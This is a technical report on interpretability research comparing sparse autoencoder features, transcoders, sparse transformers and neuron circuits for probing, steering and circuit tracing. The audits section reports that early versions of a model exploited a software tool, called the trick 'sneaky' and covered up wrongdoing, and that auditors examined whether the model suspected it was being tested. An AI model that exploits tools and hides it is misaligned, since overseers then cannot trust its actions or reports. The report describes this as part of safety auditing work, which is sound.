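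Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept direction has almost no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any random starting direction. The calculation is correct, but a feature can be useful without being that close to the concept. They also tried tighter limits, and with a minimum similarity of 0.95, probing accuracy fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. Even this limit allows a feature to have a similarity of 0.31 with a concept direction, so the soft-frozen decoder is better described as a restricted SAE than as a random one.

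The tests also raise the scores of random components somewhat. Sparse probing picks the best feature for each concept from tens of thousands, and some will correlate with the concept by chance. For causal editing, Karvonen and colleagues train a mask on 7,000 examples to choose which features to change, so a well-chosen combination of features can score well even if each means little individually. The baselines all use activations from a trained language model, so even a random encoder direction can capture information that the model learned.

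### What the controls imply about features

These results mainly show that the usual scores aren't enough to establish that an SAE's features are real, not that the features are meaningless. Suppose 90% of the features a model really uses score above 0.8, but so do 80% of control features. A score above 0.8 then raises the odds that a feature is real by a factor of only 90/80, or about 1.1, which is weak evidence in its favour. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their results a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

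The same reasoning applies to their conclusion that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the setup. They base this on frozen TopK SAEs scoring close to a fully trained one on Gemma-2-2B. But if the scores can't detect true features, they can't show that the trained TopK SAE failed to find them.

A test of a particular feature can still provide strong evidence. When Bricken and colleagues removed their Arabic-script feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic, as the feature's description implied. Removing a random direction would be unlikely to have such a selective effect. Researchers can make such a test more convincing by also running it on a frozen baseline and reporting how often the baseline's features pass. Korznikov and colleagues recommend running their baselines alongside any new SAE design. They did not test transcoders, so the gaps may differ in size there.

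Another approach is to build the features into the model. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes transformers in which each MLP layer receives only a sparse code, so any feature the layer acts on has to appear in that code. On three well-studied circuits, researchers had to edit fewer of these features than features from SAEs trained afterwards to change the model's answer.

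### The Sparse Transformer

In October 2026, three of the researchers behind the frozen baselines released a small language model whose neurons can serve as the known answer. Korznikov and colleagues trained this Sparse Transformer on short children's stories. It has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Each MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where the rows of V_in are the neurons' input weights and the columns of V_out are their output weights. The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer and keeps only the eight most active on each token. The layer's output is therefore exactly what an SAE assumes, a sum of a few vectors from a large fixed set.

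The researchers sampled 100 neurons from each model. They had GPT-4o-mini describe each neuron and predict which of 20 passages activated it. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active per token | Interpretation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same prediction loss | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |

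The sparse model scores 43% higher than the dense model with the same loss, and its margin above chance is about three and a half times as large. Width alone explains little of this difference, since the equally wide dense model scores only 0.667. However, the comparison doesn't include an untrained Sparse Transformer, and the results on random models show that units can be readable without learning.

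Experiments on the neurons' effects help fill this gap. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. A search found 11 neurons that preserve about 96% of this probability when the researchers set all the others to zero. Removing these 11 leaves 20% of the probability, while removing 11 random neurons has almost no effect. One of the 11 responds to a character's hunger, and setting its activation to a strongly negative value made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely.

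Of 16 prompts, 15 needed at most 50 neurons to preserve 95% of the predicted word's probability, and the median was 12. Other sets of neurons may also be sufficient. For a prompt ending in "looked in the", three neurons preserved the prediction "mirror", but removing them left 90% of its probability because other neurons supported the same word.

### Recovering the known neurons

Korznikov and colleagues next tested whether SAEs and transcoders could find the neurons of the model's third MLP layer. Both had 8,192 features with eight active, the same counts as the layer's neurons. The SAE was trained on the layer's output.

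For each neuron, the researchers found the feature whose decoder direction was most similar to the neuron's output weights. The average similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. By my estimate, 8,192 random directions in this space would score about 0.24, so the SAE's features matched the neurons better than chance but were still far from a full match. The transcoder also had a lower reconstruction error, at 1% compared with 3.8% for the SAE.

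The SAE failed even though the layer's output fits the SAE's assumptions perfectly. The transcoder did better than the SAE even when the researchers changed the number of active features or used BatchTopK or Matryoshka training, so that the transcoder no longer had the same form as the layer. Matching the layer's form therefore does not fully explain its advantage. The input apparently provides information about the neurons that the output alone does not.

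Even the transcoder did not fully recover the neurons. Its average similarity to them was well below one, although it had the right width, the right sparsity and a very low error. Its encoder directions matched the neurons' input weights less closely, with a similarity of 0.564. A transcoder trained on an ordinary model, where nobody knows the right width or sparsity, could well do worse.

To study how polysemantic neurons arise, the researchers also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the model's sparse layer of 8,192. Each sparse neuron mainly influenced about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. For example, one dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, time expressions, verbs after "they", and the words "again" and "in". The dense neurons' weights resembled weighted averages of the corresponding sparse neurons' weights, with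 a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled baseline.

This result fits the superposition hypothesis well, and it comes from units learned from real text rather than invented ones. It shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons, but an ordinary model doesn't start with a sparse layer and compress it.

The paper also reports that sparse neurons that often fire together share more of the same dense neurons. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers measured each sparse neuron's footprint as the average dense activity on the tokens where it fires. Two sparse neurons that fire on the same tokens will therefore have similar footprints, regardless of how the dense layer represents them.

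### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

The Sparse Transformer limits how many neurons are active, but each neuron can still connect to every coordinate of the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. They also limited activations, but much more loosely than the Sparse Transformer does, keeping a quarter of them at each point.

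"Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits" tested weight-sparse models trained on Python code on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it when they fixed everything else in the model at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same prediction loss. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

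The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the prediction.

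The researchers used a second circuit to predict a mistake. The model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. A long list dilutes this average, so the model should mistake a nested list for a flat one if the list is long enough. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The correct prediction is much stronger evidence than a readable description, because a wrong account of the circuit would probably not have predicted the error.

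*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, extends the approach from circuits to single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

### What sparsity costs

Sparse neurons need more width to reach the same performance. The Sparse Transformer required eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense model with the same loss. Across 35 models of different widths and sparsities, Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss closely followed

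L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the layer's width as a multiple of the residual stream's and K is the number of active neurons. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer about 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. This is a moderate price, but the formula comes from tiny models of children's stories. Very wide, very sparse layers also waste neurons. With 16,384 neurons and eight active, 23% were dead.

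Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse-weight models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Current chips are built to multiply dense matrices, and better software can make up only part of the difference. The team could not scale past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

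### Do sparse neurons stay polysemantic?

The sparse neurons that Bricken and colleagues tried in 2023 stayed polysemantic, as their one-neuron calculation predicts when neurons are scarce. The Sparse Transformer is good evidence that sparse neurons in a wide layer don't have to be polysemantic. Its neurons had a high average score, and the researchers found a specific concept for each of the 20 random neurons they inspected by hand, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

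If a scarcity of neurons is the cause, as the 2023 explanation holds, neurons should become harder to interpret as a sparse layer gets narrower. Korznikov and colleagues trained 28 sparse models of different widths but report an interpretation score for only one, so their results don't yet test this directly. All the models are public, so other researchers could run the test.

The training text matters too. Children's stories involve far fewer concepts than the mixture of web pages, code and scientific papers that Bricken and colleagues used, so 8,192 neurons may be enough for the stories but too few for the mixture. OpenAI's results suggest that the problem returns with harder material. In the more complex circuits, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may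 always be useful to a model, or that layers with millions of units, as in large SAEs, might remove it.

### Connecting sparse models to existing ones

Neither method makes the neurons of an existing model clearer, because both require training a new one. Gao and colleagues tried to get around this by training a sparse model together with *bridges* to an existing dense model. At each layer, a bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. It has the same form as an SAE, except that its features also have to work as the sparse model's activations.

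This let the researchers change one readable unit in the sparse model and apply the corresponding change to the dense one. When they switched a unit from "double quotation mark" to "single quotation mark", the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a unit that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a smaller effect. The researchers describe both results as preliminary, and they tested only a four-layer dense model.

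## Detecting and steering with features

If a feature captures one of a model's concepts, people should be able to use it to detect that concept in the model's activity or to make the model express it. Other methods already do both, so researchers can compare features with them without first deciding whether features are the model's own units. Three groups ran such comparisons in 2025, and features performed worse in all of them. Features have been more useful for finding concepts nobody had thought to look for.

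### Classifying text with features

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on a front page. They trained classifiers on Gemma-2-9B's residual stream at the last token of each text. The SAE classifiers used only the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts. The baselines, which included logistic regression (a standard linear classifier), used the whole residual stream vector. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" text above a random "no" text, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

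The team then tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the set of baseline methods improved results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on new examples. They picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly.

Features might help more when training data are scarce or unreliable. A classifier restricted to a few readable concepts has less opportunity to fit chance patterns in its training examples than one that uses thousands of raw numbers. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this under four conditions.

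| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels corrupted | No better than logistic regression |
| Changed text | Eight tasks with translated or otherwise altered text | Often worse than logistic regression |

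One of the changed-text tasks was to recognise sentences containing "living room". A single feature did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one, so it represents something narrower than its description, "mentions of living rooms". Absorption can cause similar misses within one language.

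Irrelevant features were a smaller problem. When the team dropped features whose descriptions seemed unrelated to the task, the AUC on changed text rose by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for another task, much less than it had fallen when the text changed.

An earlier Anthropic study had found SAE classifiers slightly ahead of its baseline on one dataset. The study used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, instead of its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE classifiers won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then added a baseline that learns which tokens to read, and the share fell to 8.7%. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the team found a strong baseline.

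### Harmful intent and the reconstruction error

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect prompts that ask for something harmful. They trained classifiers on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on different collections of prompts, with jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. The test also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking the model to repeat it in capitals. The team expected a few good features to capture the relevant information without incidental patterns, and so to work better on new prompts.

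The opposite happened. A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. No single feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together fit it and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the reason is the reconstruction error ε. Since x = x̂ + ε, a linear probe with weights w computes

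w·x = w·x̂ + w·ε

A probe trained only on the reconstruction cannot use the second term. To measure the effect, the DeepMind team trained a linear probe on x̂ alone. On prompts similar to the training data, its AUC was only 0.0018 lower than that of a probe on x. On the new prompts, where the probe on x had an AUC of 0.999, it was 0.048 lower. The probe on x̂ therefore ranked a harmless new prompt above a harmful one about 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the probe on x. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

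Smith and colleagues suspect several other causes. The dictionary may lack some of the relevant concepts or represent them badly, and it may contain features for accidental patterns that are just as easy to pick. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. In that case, even a perfect dictionary would give a poor detector.

The team stopped giving priority to fundamental SAE research because of its own result and other groups' failures on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. It concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be "a game-changer for interpretability", but did not call them useless, and DeepMind released its Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries later that year. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe benefited from a correction the team made after inspecting features. The team had noticed that only the harmless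 training examples contained questions, and fixed this before training the final classifiers.

### Steering towards a chosen concept

Steering a model means changing its activations so that its answers express a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of doing this at two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 500 concepts at each layer. A language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero, as when a fluent answer leaves out the concept or an answer mentions the concept but is repetitive nonsense.

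They also tested how well each method detects the concept in labelled text. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
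| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means takes the average activation on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. With 144 labelled texts per concept, this simple method beat the SAE features on both tasks.

Missing concepts can't explain much of the SAE's poor results, because Wu and colleagues took the 500 concepts from descriptions of the SAE's own features. For detection, most of the problem was the choice of feature. Using the labelled texts to choose the feature that best separated the two groups raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. The original descriptions were evidently often wrong or too shallow, and Wu and colleagues say these descriptions tend to name single tokens and miss broader ideas. Still, 0.917 is not impressive on this test, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

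The better detectors were no better at steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but was worse than the SAE at steering. Steering with a direction that detects a concept in the activations therefore doesn't necessarily make the model express that concept.

### Choosing features by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly track what is in the text, from output features, which mainly affect what the model writes. To calculate a feature's output score, they list the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. They then run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," with the feature turned up strongly, and measure the probability of the highest-ranked of those tokens. The score takes one run per feature and needs no labelled text.

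A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary" but has an output score of almost zero. When the researchers turned it up, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81, and when it was turned up to a suitable strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. Features with high output scores were mostly in the last third of the layers, and few features scored highly on both input and output.

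On AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580 at these layers, and prompting about 1.07.

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but their baseline is AxBench's original SAE scores, which were lower than those in their own unfiltered rerun. Over that rerun, filtering improved the score by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The new averages also cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the competing methods were tested on all concepts. The output score can identify features that steer well, but concepts without such a feature still require another method.

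Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blamed the descriptions instead. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users attach tags such as "baseball", and matched each tag with features that fired often in posts with that tag and rarely elsewhere. On several of the site's forums, the matched features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but not as well as prompting. Adding the output score helped only modestly, so most of the gain came from accurate labels. But they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, and prompting also did better on these simple labels than on AxBench's. The concepts were therefore easier, so the comparison with LoRA's old score makes the features look somewhat better than they are.

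Later results in 2026 cast doubt on whether accurate labels are enough for steering. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined features whose activations were strongly associated with the model's answer. The association was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of steering with them, and the two had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features with the highest activation statistics were not the best for steering.

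Measuring the effect first has not fully solved the problem. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) discarded features that barely changed the model's output probabilities. Even so, 46% of the features at layer 36 of a 9-billion-parameter model needed a steering strength above the highest one tested, compared with 2.7% at layer 20. *From Input to Output* (2026) combined descriptions of what activates a feature with descriptions of how it affects the output. On 500 pairs of concepts and features from Gemma-2-2B, selecting features this way scored 30.5% higher than selecting them by output score, on a measure that averages over how many pairs are kept. It scored 23.2% higher than using no filter, which implies that the output score did slightly worse than no filter in this model.

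None of the three large comparisons from 2025 included MLP neurons. Their baselines used the whole residual stream, so they show that features do worse than simple supervised methods but not whether features do worse than neurons. Arad and colleagues consider polysemantic neurons poor candidates for steering but did not test any, and earlier researchers had steered models through small groups of them. For classification, the best direct evidence is still the sparse-probing comparison by Ye and colleagues, in which neurons and features scored about the same. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger in which neurons did better than SAE features at separating facts about geography.

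### Looking for concepts nobody has named

In all these tests, the researchers knew the concept before they started. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this is why features performed worse. Researchers who can define a concept can collect examples of it and train a classifier that can use everything in the activation. If they can't yet name the concept, they have no examples to collect, but they can search a dictionary's thousands of readable candidates for any that are related to the outcome of interest.

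Movva and colleagues used SAE features to study why some news headlines attract more readers than others. They trained an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts, and selected the features that best predicted readership. A language model then turned each feature into a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic modelling or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. It also did better than selecting single coordinates of the embedding, which are the closest thing to a neuron baseline in this work, although they are not MLP neurons.

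An unreliable feature can still be useful here. For example, a feature that fires on only 60% of headlines about protests may still predict readership well enough for a researcher to notice it. The researcher can then label every headline for protests, by hand or with a language model, and use those labels instead of the feature to test whether protest headlines predict readership. A monitor that relies on such a feature has no later step to correct for what the feature misses.

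The search can produce many false positives. Among 16,000 features with no relation to readership, about 800 would pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which brings the method to economics, therefore combines the search with tests designed for many hypotheses. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers account for other variables when they select features. For example, they could look for headline concepts that predict readership among articles on the same subject.

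Researchers have used the same approach to compare models. They give two models the same prompts, run an SAE on the answers and look for features that are more common in one set. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used this method to generate hypotheses, including that Grok-4 anticipates a user's next need more often than other models do. Peng and colleagues report that another group found the larger of two OLMo models better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Companies train chatbots on data about which answers people prefer. Movva's group examined such data and found that people often preferred toxic answers and often rejected answers that stressed environmental sustainability.

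Features can also expose errors in a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that fires on ungrammatical sentences and often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. When three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. Logistic regression could also reveal the bad labels, so finding them didn't strictly require an SAE. But on the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, probably because the SAE learned it without those labels.

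These successes are weak evidence about a model's internal units, because most of them only require features to be readable and related to something in the texts. Smith and colleagues make a similar point when they suggest using an SAE on one model to check another model's training data.

### Audits by AI developers

Auditors of a new model also search for unknown concepts, because they can't list in advance everything that might be wrong, but they want to learn about the model itself. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) describes the company's first use of mechanistic interpretability tools in such an audit. In its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic included SAE features among the "practical tools for investigating model behavior."

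Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, the auditors looked at features in two episodes where early versions of the model covered up wrongdoing. In one, the model found a way to exploit a software tool and called the trick "sneaky". Features for backdoors, software vulnerabilities and malware were active at the time. But these features would probably also be active when a model analysed someone else's exploit, so their activity alone doesn't show that they contributed to the behaviour.

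Text descriptions of activations are now an alternative to features for this kind of search. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (May 2026) noted that SAE features can have unpredictable gaps in coverage and replaced the dictionary of features with ordinary text. One copy of the language model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy reconstructs the activation from the description alone. The two are trained together, and the reconstructions explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

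The Anthropic team used these descriptions to investigate why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. In a separate test on a model with a planted fault, AI agents that could read such descriptions found the cause more often than agents with other tools.

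The descriptions can also be wrong. They usually get the general theme right, but given a passage about a royal dynasty, for instance, they may name a king whom the passage never mentions. In the language-switching case, the auditors could check the suggestion against the training data. They had no such check for whether the model privately suspected that it was being tested, so they looked at whether the reported suspicion varied as expected. It was more common in test conversations than in real ones, and it fell when they made the test prompts more realistic.

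## Tracing circuits through neurons instead of features

Like the detection and steering comparisons, most work on circuits left out MLP neurons, because researchers expected a circuit of polysemantic neurons to be too large to read. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) supported this view with an experiment on how a small model, Pythia-70M, makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 SAE features explained most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half of it.

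In January 2026, Arora and colleagues challenged this result with a larger model. They found that neuron circuits can be as small as SAE circuits if researchers measure the neurons in the right place and use a better method to choose them.

### The agreement task

Arora and colleagues used a standard benchmark of unfinished sentences, paired so that the subject is singular in one and plural in the other. The next verb should be "does" after "The athlete that the managers like" and "do" after "The athletes that the managers like". The noun nearest the verb is "managers" in both cases, so the model has to use the subject. The benchmark has four templates, the simplest of which contrasts "The parents" with "The parent". For each template, the team chose a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using 300 pairs and tested it on 40 others.

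The team measured the model's performance, m, as the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form. A logit is the model's score for a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. To test a circuit of neurons, they let its neurons work normally and set every other neuron to its average activation, which they call mean ablation. The circuit's faithfulness is

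(m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means that all the neurons are at their averages. Completeness uses the same fraction, but the first term is m when the circuit is ablated and the other neurons work normally. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name.

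For example, suppose m is 5 for the full model and 1 with every neuron ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If ablating the circuit leaves m at 1.2, its completeness is 0.2/4, or 0.05. The second measure is needed because a model may have several sets of neurons that can each do the task. A circuit containing only one of these sets could be faithful, but ablating it would lower m only slightly.

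### Where to measure a neuron

Many earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as their "neurons". The layer's second matrix, the down-projection, produces these coordinates by mixing all the hidden activations together, and in theory they have no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden activations before the down-projection, which this report calls neurons. Their circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates with the same faithfulness.

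The neurons' contributions to the task were also more unequal. The team builds a circuit by adding the units with the largest contributions first, so a few very large contributions keep the circuit small. The most important neurons were spread throughout the model's layers, while the most important output coordinates were concentrated in the last two.

This change removed most of the gap between neurons and SAE features. The remaining difference depended on how the team estimated each unit's contribution.

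### Integrated gradients

The most direct way to measure a neuron's contribution is to replace its activation with the one from the paired sentence, run the rest of the model and see how much m changes. This takes a separate run for every neuron, and even models with 2 to 4 billion parameters have over 200,000 neurons. Researchers therefore estimate these effects from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which m changes when an activation changes slightly. A single backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all neurons. If a neuron's activation is v on the original sentence and v′ on the paired one, the simplest estimate of its effect is (v − v′) multiplied by the gradient at v.

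This estimate can be wrong when the effect isn't linear. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(v − 2), and v is 4 on the original sentence and 0 on the paired one. The unit's output changes by 2, from 2 to 0. But the gradient at v = 4 is 1, so the estimate is 1 × 4 = 4.

Integrated gradients reduces this error in three steps:

1. Choose evenly spaced values between v′ and v.
2. Calculate the gradient at each value.
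3. Multiply the average gradient by (v − v′).

In the example, the gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half. The average is 0.5, which gives the correct estimate of 2. Arora and colleagues used ten values, which required ten backward passes. The method can still be noisy in deep models, where gradients may change sharply between one value and the next.

### RelP

Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass after the model processes a sentence as usual. In that pass, RelP treats each nonlinear operation as multiplication by a fixed number, the one that applied when the model processed the sentence.

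| Operation | What RelP holds fixed |
|---|---|
| Normalisation, which divides a vector by its overall size | The size it divides by |
| Attention, which adds up information from other tokens | The weight given to each token |
| SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that computes x · σ(x) | The factor σ(x), which lies between 0 and 1 |

For example, if the input to SiLU is 2, the factor σ(2) is about 0.88 and the output is about 1.76. The true gradient at that point is about 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives about 2.18, which is more than the output. With the factor fixed at 0.88, the product equals the output.

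Llama's MLP layers need one more rule because they are gated. Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with each of two sets of input weights, applies SiLU to one result, and multiplies that by the other result. Suppose the two numbers being multiplied are 3 and 2, so the activation is 6. Each number's share is its value times its gradient. The gradient is 2 for the first number and 3 for the second, so each share is 6. The shares add up to 12, twice the activation, and the total would double again at every further gated layer along a path. RelP's half rule halves each share to 3, so the total equals the activation.

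These rules ensure that the contributions add up to the right total, but they don't ensure that each contribution equals the effect of removing that unit. In the ReLU(v − 2) example, RelP would assign 4 to v and −2 to the constant, which gives the correct total of 2, but the neuron's share is still twice its real effect. The evidence for RelP therefore comes from experiments. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared its estimates with the measured effects of replacing activations in GPT-2 Large. For MLP outputs, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for the simplest gradient estimate.

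The advantage isn't universal. On a benchmark for finding circuits of attention heads and whole MLP layers, Arora and colleagues found that RelP and a simpler gradient method both had an average error of 0.08 on Llama 3.1. Two versions of integrated gradients had average errors of 0.10 and 0.16.

### About 200 neurons

On the agreement task, RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features. A circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues used RelP only to choose the neurons, and tested the circuits in the original model. The comparison was fair in that they tried both attribution methods on both kinds of unit. RelP slightly improved results for SAEs trained on MLP outputs, but not for those trained on the residual stream.

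If anything, the rules favoured the SAEs, because their circuits could include error terms, which neuron circuits don't have. Each error term counts as one unit, although it is a whole vector. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that removing the error terms from the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance, while removing those from the MLP and attention layers did less harm.

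Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and making the SAE dictionary four times wider made little difference in Gemma-2-2B. Neuron circuits were still small when the team chose them without the paired sentences, by measuring each neuron's contribution relative to zero. This matters in practice because researchers studying ordinary text rarely have a matching sentence that differs in just one respect.

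RelP alone can't explain why the result differs from the one in Pythia-70M, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP. Measuring neurons in different places probably contributes to the difference, and using different models may too. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLP layers, which Pythia lacks, let a model represent more concepts without using more neurons for each concept, but they did not test this.

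Two hundred units is a small circuit for a model of this size, but the task is also narrow. All the sentences follow four templates, and the model only has to choose between two verb forms. The neurons also aren't a complete explanation, because the attention layers keep working normally during the test. The connections are much harder to read than the list of neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the team needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

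The experiment compared neurons with SAE features but not with transcoder features, which most of the recent work on circuits uses. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* later reported that a reduced set of neurons gave a more faithful replacement model than transcoders did, while transcoders reconstructed the layers better.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues tested whether a neuron circuit can reveal steps of reasoning by giving Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin without writing down the middle step. For each question, they added up the logits of the five most likely next tokens and kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the total.

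Tracing the circuit for the Dallas question gave 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 of these by hand, using descriptions of every neuron in the model that an earlier project had generated with language models. They sorted the 23 neurons into six groups, which match the groups Anthropic had found in one of its own models with a cross-layer transcoder.

| Group | Neurons | Examples of what they respond to |
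|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "Capital" in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | "State" in several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | – |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts in which a capital comes next |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The researchers then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's most likely answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Scaling the State group never changed the top answer, so there is less evidence that the model depends on it.

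These results are good evidence that the groups affect the answer, but the team chose the steering strength separately for each group, and having a range of strengths to try makes it easier to find one that changes the answer. Steering random groups of the same size over the same range would show how often the answer changes by chance.

A test of a single neuron is more convincing because it covers all 50 questions. In layer 23, the most important neuron in the "say a capital" group has a description about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The team multiplied this neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2. In most of the questions, this alone made the model answer with the state instead of its capital, such as "Texas" rather than "Austin". The neuron therefore has a consistent role in the step from state to capital, which meets the second condition for a good unit.

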